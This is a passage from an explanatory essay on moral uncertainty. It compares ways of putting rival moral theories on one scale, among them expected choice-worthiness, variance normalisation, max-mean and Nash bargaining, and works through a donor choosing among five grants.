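Comparing theories through the content they share can also let one theory determine nearly every decision. Compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only people who already exist. Both value existing people, of whom there were about 7 billion when *Moral Uncertainty* came out. But the expected number of future people is at least tens of trillions, so even a small credence in the total view would settle most choices that affect the long run. MacAskill and colleagues deny that this is evidence against the comparison. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility dominated any calculation of expected value until physicists ruled it out, but nobody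 would have concluded that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seemed. This is a good reply, because if the result is unacceptable, the fault may lie with maximising expected value rather than with the comparison.

### What a ranking leaves out

Some philosophers prefer to set the rate by how each theory's scores are distributed, regardless of what the options are. They might equalise the gap between the best and worst options, or the spread of all the scores. The donor's original columns both run from 0 to 10, so taking them at face value already equalises the first gap.

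A method of this kind cannot preserve agreement between theories about the value of a human life. MacAskill and colleagues compare a world with no sentient creatures, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 other animals. The natural scores are 0, 100 and 100 if only humans count, and 0, 100 and 500 if each animal also counts for half a human. Giving both theories the same minimum and maximum changes the second set of scores to 0, 20 and 100, so a human life loses four fifths of its value because animals are counted too.

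The same feature has very strange implications when someone loses moral beliefs. Meursault, in another of their cases, stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. We would naturally say that he thinks less and less is at stake. But if every theory has the same spread, his own happiness must become more important as he loses his other values, until he stops valuing it too and suddenly nothing matters. These cases count heavily against treating equal spread as a fact about what is at stake. They do not rule out the separate proposal that equalising spreads is a fair way to decide between incomparable theories.

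Theories can differ in stakes even when they agree on every choice. Thomas has always thought human welfare ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He now decides that the two are equally valuable. He may have concluded that rationality adds nothing, in which case human welfare is worth a tenth of what he thought. Or he may have concluded that animals are rational in the relevant sense, in which case animal welfare is worth ten times what he thought. The resulting views rank every act and lottery identically, but everything matters ten times as much on the second, which MacAskill and colleagues call an amplified version of the first. If Thomas can coherently wonder which is true, a theory involves more than its ranking, and the sceptics' general argument fails.

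### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues explain amplification by an analogy with mass. Some metaphysicians think facts about mass are fundamentally facts about how objects compare, such as one being heavier than another. Others think each object has its own mass, and that the comparisons follow from this. Only the second view can easily distinguish our world from one in which everything is twice as massive. MacAskill and colleagues take the corresponding view of choice-worthiness, on which each option has some amount of it, measured on the same scale whichever theory is true. On Thomas's two views, the same acts have different amounts of choice-worthiness. Jennifer Carr has suggested a similar approach.

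This gives comparisons a factual basis, but it assumes that moral properties are real and come in amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two doubts. Choice-worthiness numbers may be just a convenient way to represent a ranking, and if two theories agree about every act and outcome, it is unclear what evidence could favour one over the other. MacAskill and colleagues reply that Thomas's reason for changing his mind is evidence. If he stopped believing that rationality adds value, he should favour the view on which human welfare is worth less than he thought. They argue more generally that people should revise their moral beliefs no more than the arguments require.

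That answer works for someone who starts from a view that already weighs humans against animals, but it is less helpful to someone comparing utilitarianism with a theory of rights that she has never held alongside it. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that she spread her credence over versions of each theory with different stakes, giving little to the outlandish ones. But under MEC, even a very small credence in an extreme version can decide the outcome. Suppose the donor is nearly certain that the original column for value system 2 is on the right scale, and gives the remaining credence to a version with stakes a million times higher. Cage reform wins once the average multiple passes 2.5, so to avoid that result she must give the extreme version less than about one chance in 670,000, and hardly anyone has moral credences that precise.

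The result of averaging exchange rates also depends on which theory's unit is held fixed. Suppose the donor thinks a point on value system 2's scale is equally likely to be worth four points or a quarter of a point on value system 1's. If she holds value system 1's unit fixed, the average rate is 2.125 and she funds the vaccine. If she holds value system 2's unit fixed, a point on value system 1's scale is worth 2.125 of value system 2's points on average, and she funds the clinic. Belief in a universal scale helps explain what has gone wrong. She might be unsure how much hens matter or how much patients matter. These are different doubts even though they give the same odds for the exchange rate, and believing in the scale doesn't settle which one she has. In a 2019 article, MacAskill warned against arguing straight from moral doubt to conclusions in practical ethics, partly because several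 comparisons may be reasonable.

Other defenders, including Ross, Stefan Riedener and Broome, hold that facts about what a morally unsure person should do fix the comparison. If someone should follow a theory with 10% of her credence over one with 90%, then the difference in value between her options must be at least nine times as large on the less likely theory. MacAskill and colleagues think that the stakes explain what she should do, rather than the other way round. Kate, who has 20% credence in Singer's view, feels that she should give her money away because so much more seems to be at stake if Singer is right. The proposal can still be useful when a person is surer of what to do in some cases than in others. If Kate were sure whether to donate, her judgement would put a limit on the exchange rate between the theories, and she could apply that limit to a harder case. This would make her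 judgements consistent, but it would not show that they were correct.

Sepielli suggested measuring stakes by how strongly the person would be disposed to blame someone for an act if each theory were true. The objection is that this disposition also depends on temperament. A mild person might not blame anyone very much, even on a theory under which the act is an atrocity.

### Measuring the person's own desires

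Makins proposes that the donor leave the theories' units out of the calculation. For each theory, she would ask how much she would want each grant if that theory were true, and then choose the grant with the highest expected strength of desire. Her answers all measure the strength of her own desires, so she doesn't need to convert between the theories' units. The method also applies to the Ten Commandments, which don't assign scores to actions. Someone tempted to lie to a friend about his terrible singing can suppose that lying is forbidden and ask how much she would then want to tell him the truth.

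Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires across suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint for judging options and not part of what one judges. Makins replies that people often make such comparisons, as when someone wants to go to the beach much more supposing it is sunny than supposing it is raining.

The reply is convincing, but the proposal addresses a different question from the one MacAskill and colleagues ask. Makins accepts that a donor who would care little about hens even if value system 2 were true could give its stakes a low score and fund the clinic. He is asking how a person can best pursue her own ends, and caring only moderately about morality is not irrational in that sense. MacAskill and colleagues are asking about a conscientious person, who wants to care about each option in proportion to its moral importance. She would need to know how much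 more she ought to care about cage reform if one theory were true than about the clinic if the other were, which is the comparison she lacked at the start.

### Comparing people and merging agents

Economists faced the same difficulty in comparing people's preferences long before philosophers raised it for moral theories. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. If utility only represents each person's preferences, it is meaningless to say that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. As with the donor's columns, doubling Bob's numbers may change which drinks maximise the sum.

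For people, though, the numbers may represent something real. Alice and Bob have experiences, so it makes sense to ask whether one of them is in more pain than the other, even if nobody can measure it exactly. A moral theory has no experiences to compare. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing how strongly two conscientious people would care if each fully believed one of the theories. This might help when the believers have similar temperaments. But it faces the objection that MacAskill and colleagues made to Sepielli, that how strongly a person cares may reflect her character rather than her theory.

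Merging agents are in an easier position in one respect, because they need only an exchange rate that both accept, not a true one. In a weighted sum, changing the rate has the same effect on the ranking as changing the weights. Doubling the second agent's column while keeping the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 produces the same ranking as leaving the column alone and changing the weights to 3/7 and 4/7. Two agents can therefore negotiate over a single number, without asking whether either of them wants its favourite grant more intensely. The donor cannot do this, because her credence in a theory should reflect her evidence about which theory is true, and she cannot raise it to make up for a unit she is unsure of.

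Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that two parties can bargain without first settling an exchange rate, and they see this as a reason to treat moral theories as bargainers too.

### Rankings, prohibitions and incomparable values

All of this assumes that each theory at least specifies how much better one option is than another. Commonsense morality includes many judgements that one wrong is worse than another, but few about how much worse. For theories that supply only a ranking, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

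Suppose value system 2 supplied only its order of the five grants. Cage reform would score 4, each lesser campaign 1, the vaccine −2 and the clinic −4. Under value system 1, treated the same way, the clinic scores 4, the vaccine 2 and the other three −2 each. Weighted by the donor's credences, the clinic scores 0.8, the vaccine and cage reform 0.4 each, and the lesser campaigns −0.8. She can reach a decision, but the scores leave out how far apart the grants are on each value system's scale. The vaccine was seven tenths of the way up value system 2's scale and now counts as second worst, because two campaigns that she would never fund are ranked above it.

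Absolute prohibitions raise a different problem. In a case from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, its expected choice-worthiness is minus infinity, and under MEC Doug must let the ten people die. If he also has some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting them die, both options have an expected choice-worthiness of minus infinity, and MEC can't rank them.

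MacAskill and colleagues note that infinite stakes cause the same trouble for uncertainty about facts, and they offer two ways out. Doug could treat the absolutist theory as only ranking the options and use Borda scores. Or he could compare the theories by assuming that they agree about how bad a lie is. The absolutist's claim then becomes that saving lives is infinitely less important than not lying, while the utilitarian still claims that saving ten lives matters far more than avoiding one lie. For MEC to recommend lying, Doug's credence in this comparison need only be a small fraction of his credence in absolutism. They admit that it seems more natural to assume the theories agree on the value of a life. The second solution therefore depends on giving some weight to a comparison that Doug may find contrived.

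Absolutists can also avoid infinite values. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theory on which saving lives, however many, is never worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Certain killing is never justified, but a less than 10% risk of killing can be, if it saves enough lives. MEC can work with such a theory once its unit is fixed. However, the ceiling has odd effects. For some large number of lives, a given chance of saving them would be better than a chance one hundredth smaller of saving any number, however large.

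Some theories do not even rank every pair of options. A person may be unable to compare life as an excellent clarinettist with life as an excellent philosopher, but still be sure that an outstanding career in music is better than a mediocre one in philosophy. MacAskill and colleagues suggest filling in the missing comparisons in every consistent way, and preferring one option to another only if it wins under all of them. This usually settles enough when few comparisons are missing, but it fails badly when most are. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be weighed against another's. She can save a hundred lives or spare a different person a headache. One consistent way of filling in the second view gives a trillion points to sparing the headache and one point to saving the lives, so the rule cannot recommend saving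 the hundred.

They solve this by treating every filled-in version as incomparable with utilitarianism and giving it the same spread of scores. No version then has stakes large enough to overcome its tiny credence, so saving the hundred lives wins. Tarsney objected that some of these theories seem to share content with utilitarianism. If a theory values both happiness and beauty and holds that neither can be weighed against the other, happiness should still be worth as much in that theory as in utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the person could equalise the spreads of happiness and beauty inside the theory, and then match its value for happiness with utilitarianism's. But she would then be trading happiness against beauty at a definite rate, which the theory says does not exist.

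## Putting theories on one scale by equalising variance

A donor who can find no true exchange rate between her two theories still has to choose a grant, so she could use a fair rate instead. Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in his 2000 book. In every decision, each theory's best option gets the same top score, and each theory's worst option gets the same bottom score. He compared this to an election in which every ballot counts equally, however strongly the voter feels.

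The rule is meant to secure equal say, the principle that two theories in which a person has equal credence should have equal influence over her decisions. One objection is that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, its scores should show that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that are comparable. When theories are not comparable, there are no true relative stakes for a scale to misrepresent, and a carelessly chosen scale could let one theory settle almost every decision. Equal say then seems a reasonable way to avoid taking sides. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that a person might also want equal say as a protection against fanaticism, even if she believes that a true exchange rate exists. Its three authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing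 on how theories really compare.

### Six measures of spread

Lockhart's rule equalises the range, the gap between the best and worst options. Sepielli called this arbitrary and asked why we should not equalise the gap between the best option and the average one instead. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1970 about using the same rule to compare people. He gave an example of a rule that looks equally fair, which amounts to equalising the gap between the average option and the worst.

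Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add three more candidates. The first is the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The second is the mean absolute deviation from the median, or how far the scores are, on average, from the middle score. The third is the mean absolute difference, the average gap between the scores of two options picked at random.

To equalise variance, the donor rescales each theory's scores as follows:

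normalised score of option A = (CW(A) − mean score) / standard deviation

To equalise variance, the decision-maker subtracts the mean from each theory's values and divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Statisticians call the result a z-score and use it to compare quantities that have no common unit. Subtracting the mean is optional here, because the zero point doesn't affect her choice.

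Suppose the donor counts all five grants equally. Value system 1's scores have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from it are 49, 4, 9, 9 and 9. These average 16, so the standard deviation is 4. Value system 2's scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 3.63. If she divides each score by its system's standard deviation without subtracting the mean, the clinic's total is 0.6 × 10/4 = 1.50, the vaccine's is 0.6 × 5/4 + 0.4 × 7/3.63, or about 1.52, and cage reform's is about 1.10, so she funds the vaccine. Lockhart's rule would leave the scores unchanged, because both columns already run from 0 to 10, and she would fund the clinic.

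Each method gives her an exchange rate, which is the number of points on value system 1's scale that one point on value system 2's scale is worth. The table shows the rates first with all five grants and then without the two lesser animal campaigns. As before, the vaccine wins when the rate is between about 1.07 and 2.5.

| What the method equalises | Rate, five grants | Choice | Rate, three grants | Choice |
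|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | Clinic | 1.00 | Clinic |
| Best minus mean (max-mean) | 2.33 | Vaccine | 1.15 | Vaccine |
| Mean minus worst (mean-min) | 0.43 | Clinic | 0.88 | Clinic |
| Variance | 1.10 | Vaccine | 0.97 | Clinic |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.25 | Vaccine | 1.00 | Clinic |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.14 | Vaccine | 1.00 | Clinic |

The methods give different rates only because the scores in the two columns have distributions with different shapes. If value system 2 had the same five scores as value system 1 in a different order, every method would give a rate of 1. The researcher Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about any pair of theories that are perfectly symmetrical.

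### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues first test the methods on cases. Under one theory, nearly every option is close to the best and a few are terrible. A second theory is its mirror image, with nearly every option close to the worst and a few wonderful. Because of this symmetry, it seems that a gap of a given size should count equally on both. But the first theory's mean score is close to its best score, so max-mean stretches its scale and shrinks the other's. Mean-min does the reverse, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for this reason. The donor's columns are a milder example, with value system 2's scores bunched near the top and value system 1's near the bottom, which is why these two methods give the most extreme rates in the table.

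The case against equalising the range involves a woman who is 99% sure of a bounded form of utilitarianism. Its best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives, and its worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer by lying. If the two theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first. She must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

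The other three measures of spread also depend on the options in the middle. The absolutist theory puts almost every option in one of two groups, so its scores are widely spread for their range. Equalising the spread therefore shrinks that range relative to the utilitarian theory's.

It is less clear that this saves the family. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, and the utilitarian theory scores one option in ten thousand at ten billion lives above or below zero and the rest close to zero. The standard deviation is then about 100 million lives for the utilitarian scores and half the gap between lying and not lying for the absolutist scores. Equalising variance therefore makes a lie as bad as losing 200 million lives, so even at 1% credence the lie far outweighs one family. Using mean absolute deviation from the median reduces the figure to 2 million lives, which is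 still too high to save the family. The case counts heavily against the range, but it doesn't show that variance is the right replacement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that intuitions about cases do not settle which of the three remaining measures is best, and they turn to two formal arguments.

The first argument starts from a flat theory, which rates all options as equally good and so can never affect a decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest flat theory. With five grants, each column of scores is a point in a five-dimensional space. For value system 1, the nearest flat theory in straight-line distance gives every grant the mean score of 3. The distance is the square root of 49 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 9, or about 8.9, compared with about 8.1 for value system 2. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional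 to the standard deviation, so equalising the distances also equalises the variances.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other methods. If the donor adds the five differences instead, the nearest flat theory gives every grant the median score, and the distances are 15 and 12. Equalising these gives the method based on the median. If she counts only the largest difference, the nearest flat theory gives every grant the score halfway between the best and worst, both distances are 5, and the method is Lockhart's. Infinitely many other measures of distance lie between these two extremes. Straight-line distance is the only one that treats all directions in the space alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that preferring it may be a matter of mathematical taste.

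Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. If we know nothing about how a person divides her credence and move a tiny amount of it to one theory, her choice between two options can change only if they were almost tied. The chance of a change is proportional to the gap between the two options on that theory. Giving every theory the same chance of changing a decision therefore requires equalising the mean absolute difference.

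But changing a decision about a pinprick matters less than changing one about a million lives. Suppose we multiply the chance of changing a decision by the resulting improvement, as measured by the theory. The gap now enters twice, once in the chance and once in the improvement, so we must equalise the average squared gap, which is twice the variance. The proof requires us to measure the improvement on the same scale we use to make the decision. It also assumes that we treat all options alike before we know the person's credences.

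The second argument seems stronger, because a measure of a theory's influence should probably take into account how much each decision matters. However, equalising variance gives theories equal influence only on average, over all the ways someone might divide her credence, so the theories a particular donor holds may still have unequal influence.

Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support, and in each case it follows from the assumptions that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find most natural. In their introduction, they call the conclusion tentative because it depends on that judgement. They also compare statistical methods only with each other, and do not argue that anyone should use one. In their final sentence, however, they call variance normalisation "uniquely best" without this caution. Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with them, was less satisfied. In *Intertheoretic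 utility comparison* (2018), he writes that in a certain sense the project failed, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way.

### Grants that nobody would choose

The donor would never fund either of the lesser animal campaigns, which are not on the Pareto frontier. Without them, the standard deviations are about 4.08 and 4.19. With variance equalised, the clinic scores about 1.47 and the vaccine about 1.40, so the clinic now wins. The campaigns had made the vaccine win by bunching value system 2's scores near the top, which reduced that system's standard deviation and so stretched its scale.

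The result even depends on whether the donor counts the two campaigns as one grant or two. They have identical scores, so she might regard them as versions of a single proposal. That would leave four grants on the list, and the clinic would beat the vaccine by about 1.447 to 1.441.

MacAskill and colleagues reply by giving each option a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and using those weights to calculate the mean and variance. If an animal campaign has a weight of a quarter, splitting it into two versions gives each an eighth and leaves the variance unchanged. This solves the problem when someone only redescribes an option. Gustafsson objects that it doesn't help when the person gains a new option that is just as good as an existing one. For example, a second charity might submit a proposal exactly as good as the first charity's according to every theory. The two proposals together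 would then have more weight than the first had alone, which would change the theories' scales.

Dominated options can also change the result even when they aren't duplicates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
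|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are not a serious option, because the cash transfers are better on both theories. But the experiments are so terrible for animals that including them multiplies the standard deviation of the all-species scores by about seven, while barely changing that of the other theory's scores. Equalising variance then gives the all-species theory less influence. If Abdullah is evenly divided between the theories, this method picks the disease project from the first three proposals, but the cash transfers when the rat experiments are added. Equalising the range gives the same reversal.

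Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring variance only over the options on the Pareto frontier. Abdullah could then ignore the rat experiments. The donor could ignore the lesser campaigns and would fund the clinic.

This repair makes the exchange rate between two theories depend on which other theories the person takes seriously. Suppose the donor gives a one-in-a-million chance to a third theory, on which the two lesser campaigns are equally good and the other three grants are equally bad. No other grant is now at least as good as the campaigns on all three theories, so both campaigns are back on the frontier. All five grants count again, and the vaccine beats the clinic. The donor would change her mind because of a theory that she considers almost certainly false and on which the clinic and the vaccine are equally bad.

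The frontier also contains infinitely many lotteries, so she would need to decide how much weight to give them or whether to leave them out.

### One decision at a time, or all of them together

So far the donor has rescaled her theories using only the grants she is now choosing between. Following Sen, philosophers call such methods narrow. A broad method sets the scale once, using every decision she might face, and then keeps it fixed. Suppose that over all those decisions, the standard deviation of the scores is 30 for value system 1 and 20 for value system 2. A point on value system 2's scale is then worth 1.5 points on value system 1's. On this scale, she should fund the vaccine whether or not the lesser campaigns apply.

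Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version. *Moral Uncertainty*, which appeared the same year and shares two authors with their article, prefers the narrow one, "though we are not confident".

The broad version allows some decisions to matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a serious one for a Kantian. The narrow version gives the two theories equal spreads even in that decision. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if the theories are incomparable, it is not true that the lie matters more on one than on the other. They also value the narrow version because a person can use it. To use the broad version, she would have to know roughly where each grant ranks among all possible options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty but say they are describing what makes a choice correct, not a procedure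 for making it.

Narrow methods also produce the same cycles as a parliament that counts ballots. When there are only two options, every narrow method makes the gap between them equal on every theory that prefers one to the other, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this leads to circular choices when three theories rank three options as in the Condorcet paradox. A broad method avoids the cycle by using the same scale for every choice. Measuring variance on the Pareto frontier would not prevent the cycle in a narrow method, because when theories disagree about two options, both are on the frontier.

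MacAskill and colleagues tolerate the cycles. They doubt that a person with cyclic preferences must lose money, and they cite work by the philosopher Arif Ahmed on how she could avoid this. Gustafsson answers that Ahmed's defence fails if the person reasons backwards, even minimally, from her last choice to her first.

Gustafsson has another objection to narrow variance normalisation, which doesn't depend on cycles and which also led him to give up the favourite-theory rule. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two theories and is about to read a new argument, which is equally likely to favour either theory and will raise her credence in the one it favours to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option that scores 4 on both theories and a risky one that scores 5 on the theory the argument favoured and 1 on the other. With only two options, a narrow method makes her follow the theory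 in which she has more credence, so she takes the risk whichever theory the argument favours.

If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. Her plan therefore has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1, whereas always playing safe would score 4. The same is true on theory 2. She knows in advance, without comparing the theories' units, that her plan is worse on both. Her options oddly depend on what she reads, but Gustafsson constructs a longer case without that feature.

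This is a serious problem for the narrow version. A broad method avoids it, because someone who always maximises the expected total on one fixed scale also chooses the plan with the highest expected total. A plan that is worse than another on every theory has a lower total, so she would never follow it.

A fixed scale, however, requires a probability for each decision she might face. If she used her current probabilities, the exchange rate between her theories would change whenever she learned something about her future. She might then choose an option knowing that she would later wish she had chosen differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use her fundamental prior, the probabilities she would start from before any evidence. Using this prior also allows the method to include many theories with no upper limit on value, as long as extreme options are rare enough. The variance is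 finite if each doubling in value makes an option ten times less likely, but if it makes the option only half as likely, the variance is infinite and the method gives no answer.

Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today depends on the priors she once had. He also endorses Pivato's complaint that the measure over options is ad hoc, since its defenders introduce it only because the method fails without it. They argue for keeping the measure fixed because the scales should not shift each time someone learns something, but this reason doesn't determine which prior to use. The method could require two donors with the same theories, credences and evidence about the grants to choose differently because they began with different expectations about the decisions they would face.

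Fixing the scale before learning more can also have strange effects. In a comment on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), a reader imagines someone who rescales her theories while unsure how large the universe is. She will put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism if she later learns that the universe can support far more lives than she expected, and almost none if it can support far fewer. Armstrong considered rescaling separately for each possible size, but total utilitarianism would then have less weight in a large universe and more in a small one, which is not what a total utilitarian would expect. He left the problem open.

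If the donor resets the scale for each decision, she may follow plans that are worse according to every theory she takes seriously. The broad version, which sets the scale once, seems better in principle, but it makes her choice depend on a prior that she probably cannot specify. She therefore could not use it to calculate an answer about the five grants.

### Measuring from a random choice

In 2018 Armstrong favoured max-mean, which equalises the distance between each theory's expected utility from a random choice and its utility from the best choice. He argues that an agent with a single goal exists to move the outcome from the first to the second. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets most of the methods as the amount of utility an agent would give up for control over the choice. Max-mean measures how much it would give up to replace a random choice with its own,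 and the range measures how much it would give up to take control from an enemy who wanted the worst for it. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities.

Armstrong finds it odd to measure from the worst outcome, since this seems to invite extortion. The objection is stronger when the method is used for separate agents than when one person is torn between theories, because, as he notes in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, that person has no opponent other than herself.

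His account gives max-mean a rationale, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about mirror-image theories. Value system 2's scores average 7, so a random grant scores, on average, 3 points below the best one. On value system 1's scale, the gap is 7 points. Max-mean therefore stretches the scale of the theory with the smaller gap, so that one point on value system 2's scale counts as much as 2.33 points on value system 1's.

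Armstrong's main worry about variance is that irrelevant details can change it. Suppose someone will face one of two decisions, each with a probability of one half. Each decision has two options. The first decision matters only under her first theory and the second only under her second, by the same amount. Armstrong measures variance over complete policies, which specify a choice for every situation, and here the two theories have equal variance, as one would hope. Now suppose that, before the second decision, she will notice whether the light from a distant star is slightly red or slightly blue. The colour is irrelevant to both theories, but a policy can now specify a different choice for each colour. Random policies will often choose well for one colour and badly for the other, which halves the second theory's variance. Equalising variance then stretches that theory's scale by a factor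 of about 1.41. The range and max-mean are unaffected.

Armstrong calls this a big worry, because a person could never safely ignore irrelevant facts. But the problem comes from measuring variance over complete policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose finding the variance within each decision and averaging it over the decisions a person might face. In this example, the second decision would become two, each half as likely and with the same variance as before, so the average would not change. Their version therefore avoids the problem here, though it still needs the prior.

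One reader of the 2018 post suggested giving a dollar the same value on every theory, so that far-fetched best and worst cases would not affect the scale. The reader soon noticed that this could leave a theory with no money. If each extra dollar does less good than the last, spending less on a theory raises the value of its next dollar. Setting that value equal to the other theories' then shrinks the theory's scale, so it gets even less money, and this repeats until it gets none.

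By 2019 Armstrong thought the random policy was the weak point of max-mean. The policy is unclear about whether to pick at random among outputs or among outcomes. Adding duplicate options changes it, and it includes options that no theory would recommend. He proposed measuring instead from the random dictator point, where a theory drawn by lot decides. Each theory's unit becomes the gap between its best score and its expected score at that point. The lesser campaigns then have no effect on the donor's choice, because neither of her theories would pick them.

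Her random dictator point is 6 for value system 1 and 4 for value system 2, so the gaps are 4 and 6. Dividing by these gaps gives the clinic 1.5, the vaccine about 1.22 and cage reform about 0.67. But value system 1 benefits from its higher credence twice. It starts with 1.5 times the weight of value system 2. Its higher credence also puts its random dictator score closer to its best, and dividing by the smaller gap multiplies its relative weight by 1.5 again. Its weight ends up 2.25 times that of value system 2, as if the donor's credences were about 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Armstrong noticed this double counting and considered ways to remove it, but each made the result jump abruptly in some cases.

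## Bargaining between theories with the Nash solution

People can trade without a common scale for their desires. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes Bill and Jack, who have no money but own a few things they could swap. Nash's solution is the swap that maximizes the product of their gains. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, Bill would gain 8 and Jack would gain 6, for a product of 48. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double every product, so the same swap would still be the best.

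Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this rule to give the moral parliament a precise form. They leave out the voting and treat the theories as players in a bargaining problem. The person also needs a disagreement point, the outcome that would follow if the theories reached no agreement. She considers only the options and lotteries that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory, and picks the one with the highest Nash product:

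Nash product of option A = (CW₁(A) − CW₁(d))^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(d))^p₂ × …

Here d is the disagreement point, each bracket is a theory's gain over it, and the exponents are the person's credences. If she has 60% credence in a theory, a 1% increase in its gain raises the product by about 0.6%, so the same percentage increase counts for more for theories she finds more probable.

If the donor sets the disagreement point at a score of 0 for both of her value systems, the clinic has a product of 10^0.6 × 0^0.4 = 0. Cage reform also has a product of 0, because each of these options leaves one value system with no gain. The vaccine has a product of 5^0.6 × 7^0.4, or about 5.72. She can do slightly better with a lottery that funds the clinic with probability t and the vaccine with probability 1 − t, which gives expected scores of 5 + 5t and 7 − 7t. The product is highest when t equals the difference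 between her credences, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A 20% chance of the clinic and an 80% chance of the vaccine gives expected scores of 6 and 5.6 and a product of about 5.84. If her credence in value system 1 were between 30% and 50%, she would fund the vaccine for certain.

### Nash's axioms

Nash proved that, for two players, this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions (without the exponents, since he assumed that the players were equally skilled). Kaczmarek and colleagues state them in roughly this form:

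- Scale invariance: changing the unit of a player's utilities does not change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no available outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the others.
- Symmetry: players in identical positions end up with the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

The proof is short. Scale invariance lets us choose each player's unit so that the outcome with the highest product gives both players a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. If we added outcomes to form a symmetrical set in which the gains still never add up to more than 2, the players would settle on (1, 1) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. Removing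 the added outcomes leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last axiom the players settle on it in the real problem too.

Theories with different credences are not in identical positions, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a later version of the rule that drops symmetry and allows unequal exponents. This version is still scale invariant. Doubling value system 2's column doubles its gain from every option, which multiplies every product by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, and leaves their order unchanged. Under MEC, the same doubling moved the donor's money from the clinic to the vaccine. Adding 100 to every score in the column also leaves the order unchanged, because the score at the disagreement point rises by 100 too.

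The last axiom is the most controversial. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an old suggestion by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that a player who can no longer hope for as much may settle for less. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) used different axioms to derive a rule that gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could hope for. From a disagreement point of (0, 0), each of the donor's value systems could hope for 10, and the rule gives each about 5.83, with a one-in-six chance of the clinic. If all three animal campaigns dropped out, value system 2 could hope for only 7, and the clinic's chance would rise to one in three. Nash's rule would keep it at one in five, as long as the disagreement point stayed at (0, 0). The original Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also does not take credences into account.

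### Choosing a disagreement point

Two agents considering a merger can base the disagreement point on what each would do if talks failed, but this doesn't work for two theories held by one person, who can't act on each separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and judge it by whether the resulting decisions are sensible. They mention several candidates, which give the donor very different answers.

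| Disagreement point | Scores there | What the donor does | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system's worst outcome | 0 and 0 | 20% clinic, 80% vaccine | 6 and 5.6 |
| Random dictator point | 6 and 4 | about 34% clinic, 66% vaccine | about 6.69 and 4.64 |
| No grant | 0 and −10 | clinic for certain | 10 and 0 |

The last row again assumes that value system 2 counts patients exactly as value system 1 does, so making no grant is 10 points worse than funding the clinic on both. Any grant is therefore a large improvement for system 2. Switching from the clinic to the vaccine would halve system 1's gain, from 10 to 5, but raise system 2's only from 10 to 17, so the product would fall from 10 to about 8.2. System 2's delegates are in a weaker position because they have more to lose if the talks fail. Bargaining between people often works this way, but it seems a perverse way to handle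 moral doubt, since the donor would make the worst grant by system 2's standards partly because that system rates doing nothing so badly.

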